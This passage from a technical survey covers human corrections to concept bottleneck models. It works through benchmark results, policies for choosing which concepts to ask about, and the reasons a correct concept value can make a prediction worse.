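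Their first task is to sort cartoon robots into two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. There are 7,680 robots, which differ in features such as the shape of their head, feet and ears. The probability that a robot is a Glorp is σ(4.2·s), where σ is the logistic function and

s = 6·n + 8·(pointy feet) − 3·(knees) − 2·(elbows) − 16.5

n counts how many of five features the robot has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. Each term in brackets is 1 if the robot has the feature and 0 if not. A robot with three of the five features, flat feet, and no knees or elbows has s = 1.5, so it is almost certainly a Glorp. If the same robot had knees, s would fall to −1.5 and it would almost certainly be a Drent. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and the concept detectors predict knees no better than chance, so a correct answer about knees can be very valuable.

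The researchers compared two sets of concepts. The "oracle" set has seven concepts from the rule but leaves out elbows. The "discovered" set imitates what people might list after looking at a limited sample. The robots have ten foot shapes, five pointy and five flat. All ten appear in the test data, but only six appear in training. The discovered set has a separate concept for each of those six instead of a single concept for pointy feet, which brings it to 12 concepts.

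The experiment covered four kinds of model: the standard CBM; the CEM; ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors; and ECBM, which learns the concepts and the label together from one encoding of the image. The oracle corrected concepts only on robots where a correction seemed likely enough to change the decision. The table shows accuracy with perfect corrections. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy.

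| Concept set | Model | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | CBM | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Oracle | CEM | 84.2% | 87.8% | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| Oracle | ProbCBM | 86.8% | 87.2% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| Oracle | ECBM | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| Discovered | CBM | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Discovered | CEM | 85.8% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
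| Discovered | ProbCBM | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Discovered | ECBM | 74.0% | 72.5% | 74.5% | 84.3% |

With the oracle concepts, a single correction was enough for the standard CBM to overtake the ordinary network. With the discovered concepts, it was still about two points behind after all concepts were corrected. Forty percent of the test robots had a foot shape that never appeared in training. For these robots, the true value of all six foot concepts is "no", so the concepts don't show whether the feet are pointy. With all corrections made, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the others. This is another case of the hidden concepts problem, but here the concept list could look complete to someone who had seen only the training data.

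None of the other three models outperformed the ordinary network on the discovered concepts, even though they can use information from the image that the concepts leave out and so might have recovered the missing foot shape. The CEM's embeddings did contain this information, since a probe trained on robots with the unseen shapes could recover the foot shape with 99% accuracy. A probe trained on the familiar shapes was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unseen ones, so what the model had learnt about familiar feet did not transfer reliably.

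ProbCBM replaces a corrected concept's vector with a learnt vector for "present" or "absent". For concepts its detector could not recognise, such as knees, the two vectors were nearly identical, so a correction discarded information from the image and added almost nothing. Retraining ECBM without the concept terms in its loss raised its accuracy by 8 points, which suggests that learning an incomplete set of concepts had made its image encoding worse.

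The benchmark also shows that judging a model only by its uncorrected accuracy can be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues constrained the standard CBM so that having knees could not count against a robot being a Glorp, a constraint that a well-meaning practitioner might choose. The true weight is negative, so the constraint set the model's weight to zero and the model stopped using knees. This raised the uncorrected accuracy, because g's predictions about knees had been lowering it. However, correcting every concept then gained only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model, which was more accurate once corrected.

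In another experiment, automated tools supplied the concepts. CLIP labelled the discovered concepts in one version, and in the others a language model wrote the concepts or CLIP ranked single words to use as concepts. Replacing these models' predicted concepts with the true values usually reduced their accuracy. The accuracy of the standard CBM with CLIP's labels fell from 71.9% to 53.6% once all its concepts were corrected.

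To find out why, the researchers corrected each model with its own answers, rounding every predicted probability to 0 or 1. This changed no yes/no answer, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on information in the exact probabilities, which any correction removes. This control takes little compute and needs no concept labels, so other studies could easily add it. On the oracle and discovered sets, every model was more accurate with true values than with its own rounded answers.

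The improvement also depended on the source of the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the oracle and discovered concepts correctly. The expert's corrections gave the standard CBM 42% of the improvement from perfect corrections, while the language model's gave 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly, but the language model answered at chance level about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the gains also swapped.

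### Counting the work that corrections save

Accuracy is not the only thing that corrections can improve. An organisation might want a model to handle routine cases and pass uncertain ones to a person, who could then check a few concepts instead of the whole case. For this situation, Skirzyński and colleagues define

work saved = (share of cases the model decides) − (average share of concepts a person checks)

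Suppose a model has 27 concepts and abstains on a fifth of its cases, and a person checks three concepts in each of those. The person then checks 0.2 × 3/27, or about 2.2%, of all concept predictions, so the checking is worthwhile only if it lets the model decide at least another 2.2% of all cases.

The task is to check whether an image of a completed Sudoku grid is valid. The 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains every digit exactly once, and a grid is valid only if all 27 are true. The model must be at least 99% accurate on the grids it decides, and it abstains on the rest. The table gives the work saved with images of 50 pixels per cell, where the handwriting is legible, and 10 pixels per cell, where it is hard to read.

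| Model | 50 px: no checks | Up to 3 | All | 10 px: no checks | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.6% | – | – | 4.3% | – | – |
| CBM | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| CEM | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 36.4% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| ProbCBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 39.6% | 40.5% | 26.5% |
| ECBM | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 43.4% |

The concept models saved far more work than the ordinary network even before anyone checked a concept. The researchers think this is because the ordinary network has to learn the whole rule at once and is rarely confident enough to meet the 99% target. A concept model learns to recognise each condition separately and then learns to combine them.

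The benefit of the checks is less certain. Results varied a lot between training runs, and with legible images the gain from checking up to three concepts was statistically significant only for ProbCBM and ECBM. Checking every concept could reduce the work saved. For the standard CBM, it raised the share of grids the model decided from 79.8% to 88.5%, but subtracting 14 points for the work of checking brought the work saved down to 74.5%. The CBM, ProbCBM and ECBM still deferred on 38% to 49% of the uncertain grids after a person had verified every concept. These were mostly invalid grids that broke only a few rules, and f remained uncertain because nearly all their concepts matched those of a valid grid. The CEM was more confident about such grids, and it was the only model that saved significantly more work when people checked everything.

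Small errors add up when a decision depends on many concepts. On the blurrier images, at 10 pixels per cell, each concept detector was only a few points less accurate, but the share of grids with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. If errors are independent and occur at rate ε, the chance of at least one among 27 concepts is 1 − (1 − ε)²⁷, which is about 24% when ε is 1% and 56% when it is 3%.

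Skirzyński and colleagues expect similar results in document checking, where a form is acceptable only if many conditions hold at once. They caution that their tasks are simpler than real ones, so real users may see lower accuracy and smaller savings than they report.

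## Choosing which concepts to ask about

Every correction takes someone's time. A clinician who has a minute for each X-ray can check perhaps two or three concepts, so the benefit of corrections depends heavily on which concepts the software shows her. An intervention policy is the rule for choosing them.

Asking about a concept is useful when g's prediction for it may be wrong and a different value would change the decision. A concept that g predicts with near certainty rarely needs checking, and one that f barely uses isn't worth checking even if g's prediction is very uncertain.

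A static policy asks about the same concepts in the same order for every input. Koh and colleagues used one for the knee x-rays, ordering concepts by the gain from correcting each one alone. The Greedy baseline of Chauhan and colleagues is also static, but it starts with the concept that helps most on the validation set, then repeatedly adds the one that helps most given those already corrected. This avoids putting two concepts that carry the same information at the top of the list.

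A static order is easy to use, since a clinic could print it as a short form and fill it in before running the model. However, it doesn't take into account g's predictions for the film at hand. An adaptive policy ranks the concepts separately for each input and may update the ranking after each answer.

### Scores for ranking the concepts

Shin and colleagues compared choosing concepts in random order with ranking them by each of five scores. For each input, the software scores every concept once, and the person works down the list from the highest score.

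Concept uncertainty uses only g's prediction for the concept:

sᵢ = H(ĉᵢ)

H is the entropy, which for a yes/no concept is −ĉ·ln ĉ − (1 − ĉ)·ln(1 − ĉ). It is 0 when g predicts 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when g predicts 0.5.

Contribution to the output uses f as well:

sᵢ = Σⱼ |ĉᵢ · ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ|

Here fⱼ is the output for class j, and the derivative is the rate at which that output changes with the concept's value. Because the derivative is multiplied by ĉᵢ, a concept that g predicts as absent scores close to zero however much f depends on it. The policy can therefore select concepts that g wrongly predicted as present, but it will seldom select those that g wrongly predicted as absent.

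Expected change in the prediction compares f's current output with its output under each possible answer. Let ŷ be the current probabilities of the labels, and let ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ be the probabilities after writing 0 or 1 for concept i. Then

sᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ)·KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ·KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The answer isn't known in advance, so the software weights each of the two possible answers by the probability that g gives it.

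Expected fall in entropy has the same structure, but rewards answers that would make f more certain:

sᵢ = H(ŷ) − [(1 − ĉᵢ)·H(ŷ₀) + ĉᵢ·H(ŷ₁)]

Shin and colleagues describe the policy as choosing the concept with the largest expected decrease in entropy, but they print this formula with the opposite sign, as the entropy after the answer minus the entropy before it. Software that followed the printed formula and asked about the highest-scoring concept first would start with the least informative one.

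The fifth score is the true concept error, |ĉᵢ − cᵢ|. Computing it requires answers the person has not yet given, so it cannot be used in practice and serves as a benchmark for the other policies.

Chauhan and colleagues use a different point of comparison, called Skyline. At each step, it uses the test image's true label to find and correct the concept that helps most with that image. Trying every possible order would take far too long, so Skyline considers only the next correction and approximates the best result any policy could achieve.

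### The arthritis example again

In the earlier invented example, g predicted 0.30 for a bone spur, 0.90 for joint space narrowing and 0.50 for calcification, and the model wrongly predicted "severe" with a probability of 0.60. Only the narrowing was present. The table gives each concept's score and the result of asking only about the top-scoring concept. The contribution score is computed with the logit as the only output.

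| Score | Spur | Narrowing | Calcification | First question | Probability after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept uncertainty | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.69 | calcification | 0.54, severe |
| Contribution | 0.90 | 2.25 | 0.25 | narrowing | 0.66, severe |
| Expected change | 0.152 | 0.053 | 0.007 | spur | 0.38, not severe |
| Expected fall in entropy | 0.129 | 0.055 | 0.007 | spur | 0.38, not severe |
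| True concept error | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | calcification | 0.54, severe |

Uncertainty picks calcification because g's prediction for it is the least certain, but f gives calcification so little weight that the decision stays wrong after the answer. Contribution picks narrowing, which g had already predicted correctly, and confirming it makes the wrong decision more confident. The two scores that consider both possible answers pick the spur, which fixes the decision. Even the true concept error picks calcification, because it measures the size of g's error and not the error's effect on the decision, whereas Skyline would pick the spur.

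Expected change and expected fall in entropy agree here, but they can differ sharply when f is confident. Suppose f gives severe arthritis a probability of 0.95, mostly because of one concept that g predicts at 0.90 and that has a weight of 4 in the logit. If the person answers "no", the probability falls to 0.35 and the decision flips. The concept's expected change is 0.136, almost as high as the spur's. Its expected fall in entropy is about −0.003, because a "no" would expose the mistake but also make f less certain. Choosing questions by expected fall in entropy can therefore miss those that might overturn a confident error.

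### What the policies achieved

On CUB, with an independently trained model, correcting the most uncertain concepts first halved the task error after 12 corrections, compared with 43 in random order. After 20 corrections, random order had reduced the error by less than 4%, while correcting the most uncertain concepts first had reduced it by more than 16%. On SkinCon, expected change did best among the policies that a person could use in practice, but its lead over random order was smaller. Correcting the largest true concept errors first worked extremely well on all the datasets, although it led to a poor choice in the arthritis example. A good estimate of where g is wrong would therefore be useful.

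The better scores take little time to compute. Uncertainty needs no extra runs of f, and contribution needs three runs in total. Expected change and expected fall in entropy need 2k + 2 runs for k concepts, which is 226 runs for the 112 bird concepts. With the timings given earlier, 226 runs take about 7 milliseconds, roughly a hundredth of the time a person needs for one answer.

Random order can be better when computation takes long compared with a person's answers. Shin and colleagues showed this in simulations where g was very large or answers took very little time, a case they regard as hypothetical. With the real timings for CUB, expected change kept its advantage over random order. However, it tended to select first the concepts that annotators had taken longest to label, so counting questions slightly overstates its advantage.

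#### Groups and shared budgets

When one answer covers a whole concept group, such as all wing colours, the policy has to score groups instead of single concepts. Shin and colleagues averaged the scores of the concepts in each group. Ranking groups by uncertainty still beat random order, but ranking them by contribution did not.

They suspect that averaging discards useful information, and a small example supports this. Suppose g predicts 0.6 for red wings, 0.5 for black and 0.02 for each of two other colours. The main uncertainty is between red and black, but the average entropy is only 0.39. A group in which g predicts 0.15 for all four concepts has an average of 0.42, so the policy would select that group first. Treating wing colour as one concept with several possible values, and taking the entropy over those values, would avoid the problem.

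Shin and colleagues also compared two ways to divide a fixed number of questions among cases. Suppose a radiologist has ten films to read and time for 20 questions. She could answer two questions about each film, or the software could pool the scores from all ten films and ask the 20 highest-scoring questions. Six of the films may need no questions, which leaves more for the difficult ones.

On CUB, the shared budget matched or beat equal shares with every policy except contribution, both for single concepts and for groups. Because f was linear, its derivatives were the same for every photograph, so the contribution scores gave little indication of which photographs were difficult. A shared budget requires the cases to be available together, which suits a reading list but not an emergency department.

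#### When a policy does worse than random order

When Shin and colleagues trained the model sequentially or jointly, choosing concepts by expected fall in entropy did worse on CUB than choosing them in random order. With either scheme, the label predictor f is never trained on true concept values, so a human's answer may make it more certain without making it more accurate. Shin and colleagues don't test this explanation.

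The same policy's performance also depended on how similar the classes were. In the artificial data, it did worse than random order when each class had its own distinct pattern of concepts, but it was the best usable policy when the classes formed groups of ten similar ones. Shin and colleagues think reducing f's uncertainty is an efficient way to separate closely similar classes.

The uncertainty score did worse than the other scores when the inputs were extremely noisy or when concept values varied a lot within a class. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the concept predictor g, which was so inaccurate that its uncertainty no longer indicated where its mistakes were. The contribution score worked best when most concepts were false. It got worse as the share of true concepts approached half, because the output of the target predictor f then depended on many concepts at once.

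### CooP

Chauhan and colleagues, a team at Google Research, combined uncertainty, influence on the decision and cost in a policy called Cooperative Prediction, or CooP. It works with any bottleneck model that outputs probabilities, and it doesn't change the model. The score for concept i is

scoreᵢ = α·Uᵢ + β·Iᵢ − γ·qᵢ

Uᵢ is the entropy of g's prediction for the concept and qᵢ is the cost of asking. Iᵢ is the importance of the concept:

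Iᵢ = | E[p(k | cᵢ = v)] − p(k) |

Here k is the label the model currently predicts, p(k) is its probability, and E is the average over the possible answers v, weighted by g's probabilities. Chauhan and colleagues scale the terms to run from 0 to 1 on a validation set and choose the weights α, β and γ that work best on that set.

The software asks about the concept with the highest score, writes the answer into the concept vector, reruns f and scores the remaining concepts again. Each concept's U stays the same because g predicts the concepts separately, but its I can change with every answer. The session ends when the next question would exceed the budget. The published algorithm stops there even if another question would still fit, so part of the budget can go unused.

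CooP relies on g's probabilities being accurate. If concepts that g predicts at 0.9 are present only 70% of the time, CooP will skip questions it should ask. Chauhan and colleagues therefore recalibrate the probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from the predicted probability to the share of cases in which the concept was present. They fit one function for all concepts, on the training data. A network is usually more accurate on its training data than on new inputs, so the recalibrated probabilities may still be too confident.

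#### A flaw in the importance term

In the arthritis example, the importance scores are 0.057 for the spur, 0.006 for narrowing and 0.001 for calcification. The order is sensible, but the scores are tiny for concepts that can change the probability of severe arthritis by half.

The cause is that the formula takes the absolute value after averaging over the answers, so a rise under one answer cancels a fall under the other. Suppose the probability of label k is linear in the concept, p(k) = a + b·cᵢ, and f receives g's probability ĉᵢ. The average over the two answers is

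(1 − ĉᵢ)·a + ĉᵢ·(a + b) = a + b·ĉᵢ

which is exactly the current prediction. The importance is then zero whatever the value of b. The arthritis model escapes this only because the logistic function bends, and calcification scores lowest partly because it moves the probability along a nearly straight stretch of the curve.

In a more extreme case, importance misses a concept whose answer settles the decision. Let f's logit be 0 and let one concept, which g predicts at 0.5, have a weight of 6. A "yes" moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, and a "no" moves it to 0.05. The concept's importance is zero, but its expected change is 0.50, out of a possible 0.69 for a yes/no label.

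Taking the absolute value before averaging would fix this. The scores in the arthritis example would then be 0.252 for the spur, 0.099 for narrowing and 0.060 for calcification. CooP's uncertainty term also partly compensates, because cancellation is most complete for concepts with predicted probabilities near 0.5, where U is highest. Cancellation therefore affects the combined score less than the importance term alone.

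Suppose the largest importance on the validation set is 0.1. After scaling, the spur has an uncertainty of 0.88 and an importance of 0.57, while calcification has an uncertainty of 1.00 and an importance of 0.01. With no cost term, CooP selects the spur first as long as β is at least about a fifth of α. If α and β are both 1, the spur's score is 0.44 higher. With those weights, if only a radiologist can judge spurs and the extra cost multiplied by γ is more than 0.44, CooP selects calcification first.

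#### Results on birds, chests and knees

Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on CUB, CheXpert and the OAI knee x-rays, using independently trained bottleneck models and an oracle to supply the answers. Jointly trained models gave similar results.

The static Greedy order beat random order on all three datasets, and CooP beat Greedy, with much of the gain coming in the first five questions. The size of the gain is unclear because Chauhan and colleagues report two figures without reconciling them. The abstract reports a 5–10% improvement over competitive baselines with five questions, while the results section reports 20–25% over any static baseline.

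Chauhan and colleagues also compared CooP with active feature acquisition, an older line of work in which each additional feature a classifier requests has a cost. They used a method by Shim, Hwang and Yang that learns what to ask by reinforcement learning. On the birds and knees it started badly but improved quickly, and on the knees it slightly overtook CooP after the first few questions. On the chest x-rays it was no better than random order, even though they had tuned its trade-off between accuracy and cost separately for each number of questions. They blame the method's need for a lot of data and its use of a trade-off fixed during training.

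CooP needs little data because it has only the weights to tune. On CUB, it reached its best performance with less than 20% of the validation set, or fewer than 240 photographs. Uncertainty alone and the change in the label's probability alone each beat Greedy, and combining them beat either one. Skyline was clearly better than CooP on all three datasets, so a better policy could gain more from the same number of questions, but no real policy could close the whole gap because Skyline knows the true label. Some corrections reduced accuracy even for Skyline, which the team attributes to its one-step search and to concepts that are rare in the training data.

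For the tests with unequal costs, Chauhan and colleagues consulted domain experts and gave the chest x-ray concepts costs of 1, 3 or 10, depending on how hard they are to label. They found no such natural costs for the bird and knee concepts, so they drew random costs between 1 and 7 and averaged the results over ten draws. CooP performed better with the cost term than without it at the same total cost, and both versions beat the baselines.

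### Questions that nobody looking at the photograph can answer

Chauhan and colleagues illustrate CooP with two bird photographs. Greedy selects bill shape and wing colour, which are visible. CooP selects the colour under the tail, which is in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which are closed. Chauhan and colleagues present this as an advantage because g cannot predict these concepts from the image.

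A person often can't identify concepts that are hidden in a photograph, but the oracle still answers from CUB's per-species labels. A policy that picks uncertain concepts will tend to choose these hidden ones, so on CUB it probably benefits from this unrealistic knowledge more than random order does. The advantage is real if the person has another source of information, as when a clinician can examine the knee.

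Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, add the person's confidence to the criteria for choosing a concept. Their policy considers the uncertainty of the concept predictor g, the concept's weight in the decision and how reliably the person can correct it. They take the person's confidence from CUB's visibility ratings, which run from 1 for "not visible" to 4 for "definitely visible". On a standard jointly trained bottleneck, the policy with all three parts gave the best accuracy curve.

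The ratings come from the people who labelled the photograph, so before choosing a question, the policy already has data on whether a person could see the feature. Software in a clinic would have to predict that or let the person skip the question. Policies that account for experts' mistakes face a similar problem.

### Asking about several concepts together

All the scores so far consider one concept at a time, so they can miss questions that matter only in combination. For example, a Sudoku grid is valid only if every row, column and block is correct. If f applies this rule to rounded predictions and g wrongly gives two rows a probability of 0.4 of being correct, the model rejects the grid. Checking either row alone can't change that, because the other still fails, so both rows get a score of zero.

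Skirzyński and colleagues score sets of concepts for this reason. The responsiveness of a set is the probability, according to g, that the answers would change the decision:

resp(S) = Σₐ p(a | S)·[the decision changes under answers a]

The sum runs over every combination of answers a for the concepts in S, and the bracket is 1 or 0. Each of the two Sudoku rows alone has a responsiveness of 0, while the pair has 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In the arthritis example, the spur has a responsiveness of 0.70 and narrowing has 0.10. Calcification has 0 because neither answer about it would flip the decision.

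The software picks the best set of concepts within the budget, but asks a person about them only if the score is above 0.2. The threshold therefore also determines which cases get a person's attention. It works like a budget shared across cases, but can be applied without having all the cases in advance.

Searching all sets is practical for the 7 to 12 concepts in the robot task. The 112 bird concepts form 227,920 sets of three, each with eight combinations of answers, so searching them all takes about 1.8 million runs of f for every photograph.

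Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead find combinations of concepts in advance. They round the predicted concepts to 0 or 1 and train a sum of small decision trees to imitate f. Each path through a tree tests at most three concepts. An input follows one path through each tree to a leaf, which adds a contribution to each class's score. The software ranks these paths by how much the size of the contributions varies across classes, and the person checks the concepts on the highest-ranked path.

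A path that adds the same amount to every species can't change the outcome, and the ranking correctly puts it last. But because the ranking uses the variance of absolute values, a path that adds 1 to half of the species and subtracts 1 from the other half would also have zero variance, even though it separates the two halves. CooP has a similar flaw. The ranking also ignores g's uncertainty, because rounding gives the trees the same input for a concept predicted at 0.51 as for one predicted at 0.99.

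Shen and colleagues tested the ranking on CUB and on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which each species' usual background changes between training and testing. They kept the original linear f and compared three ways of choosing which concepts to ask about. The tree ranking recovered far more accuracy than ranking by f's own weights and predicted values.

In a second comparison, the trees replaced f. Before any correction, they were less accurate than the linear model, at 75.9% against 79.8% on CUB and 47.9% against 51.8% on TravelingBirds. They overtook it after three rounds of questions on CUB and after one on TravelingBirds. A round covers up to three concepts, so three rounds can require nine answers. The comparison favours the trees in a way unrelated to the ranking, because they received corrections as 0 or 1, as in their training, while the linear f received the 5th or 95th percentile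 of past logits.

Shen and colleagues' text experiments used news articles and restaurant reviews, with either a small transformer or a linear layer as f. Three PhD students in statistics or computer science labelled the concepts in a small set of inputs that the model had got wrong. With the linear f, the tree ranking needed fewer rounds to correct a decision and left fewer decisions that no suggested correction could fix. Ranking by the linear weights did worse than random order. In one review, the diner praised everything except the loud music and gave 4 stars, but the model predicted 5. The tree ranking put "Customer Expectations", "Overall Satisfaction" and "Service Quality" first, and one round corrected the predicted rating.

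### Matching the policy to the model and the cost

Expected change is a good default for a model with independent training and up to a few hundred concepts. It considers both possible answers without letting their effects cancel out, and it takes a small fraction of the time a person needs to answer. If each run of f is slow, as it might be with a large transformer, concept uncertainty is a faster choice, and it did far better than random order on CUB.

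Both scores use g's probabilities, so they are less reliable when g is inaccurate or badly calibrated. A static order may then be safer, since it is based on gains measured on validation data. For sequentially and jointly trained models, each candidate policy needs to be tested against random order, and expected fall in entropy is the least likely to beat it.

When some answers cost much more than others, the cost has to enter the score. CooP subtracts it, which requires a weight to balance the cost against the other terms. For their Sudoku task, Skirzyński and colleagues divide by it instead, with a score they take from earlier work by Joren and colleagues:

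sₖ = ĉₖ·(1 − ĉₖ)·|p₁ − p₀| / costₖ

p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the label after answers of 1 and 0. The absolute value applies to the gap between the two answers, so nothing cancels, and there is no weight to tune. With equal costs, the arthritis concepts score 0.115 for the spur, 0.047 for narrowing and 0.030 for calcification. If judging the spur costs ten times as much, its score drops to 0.011 and the policy asks about narrowing first. The software stops asking when the model is certain enough to decide, when no remaining answer would change the probability, or when the budget runs out.

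Learning a policy from data could in principle close part of the gap to Skyline, but it needs enough labelled cases, as the chest x-ray result for active feature acquisition shows. IntCEM, a concept embedding model by Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, learns its policy while the network is training, so it isn't an option for a model already in use.

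## When a correct concept value makes the prediction worse

Setting a concept to its true value sometimes lowered accuracy even under Skyline, the benchmark policy that uses the true label to choose each question. False values predictably do damage, whether they come from a person's wrong answer or from a rule that writes 0 for a feature hidden in the photograph. A true value can lower accuracy for several reasons, each with its own symptom and remedy.

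### Errors that cancel each other

In the simplest case, a correct concept value makes the prediction worse even though the model has no defect. The invented arthritis predictor from earlier starts from −3 and adds 3 times the spur value, 2.5 times the narrowing value and 0.5 times the calcification value. A new film shows a bone spur and calcification but no narrowing, and the patient's arthritis is severe. g predicts 0.20 for the spur, 0.95 for narrowing and 0.60 for calcification. The loss in the table is −ln of the probability the model gives to "severe", so lower is better.

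| Concepts corrected | Spur | Narrowing | Calcification | Logit | Probability | Decision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.57 | severe | 0.57 |
| Narrowing | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | −2.10 | 0.11 | not severe | 2.22 |
| Narrowing and spur | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.57 | severe | 0.55 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | severe | 0.47 |
| Spur only | 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 2.68 | 0.94 | severe | 0.07 |

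g's mistake about the spur lowers the logit by 2.4, and its mistake about narrowing raises it by almost the same amount. Correcting only the narrowing leaves the spur mistake with nothing to balance it, so a right decision becomes wrong. Correcting the spur as well makes it right again.

The order of corrections therefore matters. If the radiologist corrects the spur first, the decision stays right throughout. Expected change would select the spur first, with a score of 0.104 against 0.025 for narrowing. A ranking by true concept error would start with narrowing, because its predicted value of 0.95 is further from the true value of 0 than the spur's 0.20 is from 1. A radiologist who fixes the most obvious mistake first might also start with narrowing.

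Whether such cases raise the average error depends on how the mistakes are related. Let e be the error that one concept's wrong value adds to the logit, and r the error that all the other concepts add. Correcting the concept changes the average squared error of the logit from E[(e + r)²] to E[r²], which is a change of

−E[e²] − 2·E[e·r]

If the mistakes are unrelated and average to zero, the second term vanishes, and the correction helps on average even though it hurts on some inputs. It hurts on average only if e and r have opposite signs often enough for −2·E[e·r] to exceed E[e²]. Joint training can produce this pattern because the task loss depends only on the total error, so g and f can learn mistakes that offset each other.

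A true value can also make the prediction worse when the input is unusual. A few black terns have white underparts, and entering the true colour for one of them lowers the predicted probability of "black tern". This is the right response to the evidence, because white underparts are much more common in other species, and better training would not remove the effect. On average, though, a predictor that always gave the exact probability of each label would not do worse with one more fact. A correction can still make predictions worse on average, because it replaces g's number instead of adding to it, and because f only approximates those probabilities.

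### Causes that raise the average error

In a jointly trained model, only the concept loss ties a concept's number to its meaning. Koh and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 0.01 in one knee model, and the model's error rose slightly when they replaced all its predicted concepts with true ones. Suppose that such a model never predicts more than 0.4 for a spur and that f has adapted with a weight of 10. A clear spur then adds 4 to the logit. If someone sets the value to 1, the spur adds 10, which pushes the prediction much too far even though g had already detected the spur.

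Such drift shows up as an error that stays higher even after someone has corrected every concept. The concept weight is a poor guide to it, because Koh and colleagues used the same weight of 0.01 on birds and got a concept error of 3.1%, slightly below the sequential model's 3.4%. They also point out that the average can be good even when g predicts some concepts badly, so each concept needs to be checked separately.

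Correcting a concept replaces g's exact probability with a 0 or 1, which makes the prediction worse when it deletes leakage, the extra information about the label in that probability. This probably happened on SkinCon, where Shin and colleagues found that corrections raised the average task error of their sequentially and jointly trained models, whichever rule they used to choose the concepts. The jointly trained model's error was already low without corrections. They attribute the increase to the dataset and its limited concepts, and mention leakage as a possible explanation, but they did not measure it.

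To test directly whether f uses the exact concept probabilities, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced them with the model's own rounded answers and checked whether accuracy dropped.

A residual pathway causes problems because it doesn't change when someone corrects a concept. Suppose training has split the spur's weight of 3 into 1 on the named concept and 2 on a residual number that responds to the same bright patch. When the radiologist deletes the spur, she removes only a third of its effect. Her edit also gives f inconsistent inputs, with no spur in the concept and a spur in the residual, which probably never happened in training.

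A model that relies heavily on the residual barely responds to its concepts, and setting them to false values reveals this as well as setting them to true ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests both and finds that models scoring higher on its measure of representation integrity gain more from true concept values and lose more from false ones. It favours the explanation that less information bypasses the concepts in these models.

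Corrections can fail to change a prediction for other reasons. In one experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues, ProbCBM labelled every robot a Glorp, and corrections rarely changed the label because the model's vectors for a concept being "present" and "absent" were nearly identical. Such a model can look accurate when most robots are Glorps, but an expert has no reliable way to catch the rare Drents.

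Finally, even when the concept set is complete, a correction can create a combination of concepts that f never received in training. Suppose that every training bird with black wings also had a black back. If g misses both features and a person corrects only the wings, f receives black wings with a pale back. Its output for that pair depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

The typical sign is that error rises after the first few corrections, then falls as the remaining concepts are corrected. The ECBM in the robot benchmark behaved this way with the oracle concepts. Under a second labelling rule, its accuracy also dropped at first, from 86.9% to 83.4% after at most one perfect correction. Skirzyński and colleagues did not test whether unfamiliar combinations of concepts were the cause.

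Cancelling errors produce the same rise and fall. To distinguish this cause from the others, one can replace a few of g's predicted values with the true ones on inputs where its yes/no answers are all right. These inputs have no wrong answers to cancel, so a rise in error points to f's handling of mixed inputs or to lost leakage. Rounding all the predictions at once shows whether leakage is involved.

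### A definition of harm

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, gave the problem a formal definition. They study hybrid models, in which f receives the predicted concepts ĉ and a residual z. For any set S of concepts, let ĉ^(S) be the concept vector with true values for the concepts in S and g's predictions for the rest. The residual keeps its value. The risk is the average task loss after correcting S,

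R(S) = E[L(y, f(ĉ^(S), z))]

and the harm is the change from the uncorrected model,

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

Correcting S is harmful if η(S) is above zero. Endpoint harm is the harm from correcting every concept, and partial harm is the harm from correcting only some. Partial harm matters more in practice because few people will check 50 or 100 concepts. If the arthritis film were the whole population, the harm would be 2.22 − 0.57 = 1.65 from correcting narrowing alone and about −0.09 from correcting all three concepts.

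Because η is an average, a safe set of concepts can still spoil individual decisions.

### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga had argued earlier in 2026 that leakage can be benign, and he proposed two conditions for it. In a hybrid model, with capital letters for the random variables, they are

- sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), for every concept i

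The subscript −i means all the concepts except i. Sufficiency requires the residual to hold everything that the input reveals about the label beyond the true concepts. Localisation requires that, given the residual and the other predictions, a single predicted concept such as the spur adds as much information about severity as its true value adds to the other true concepts. If the residual already contained the spur, the predicted value would add almost nothing, and correcting it would achieve little.

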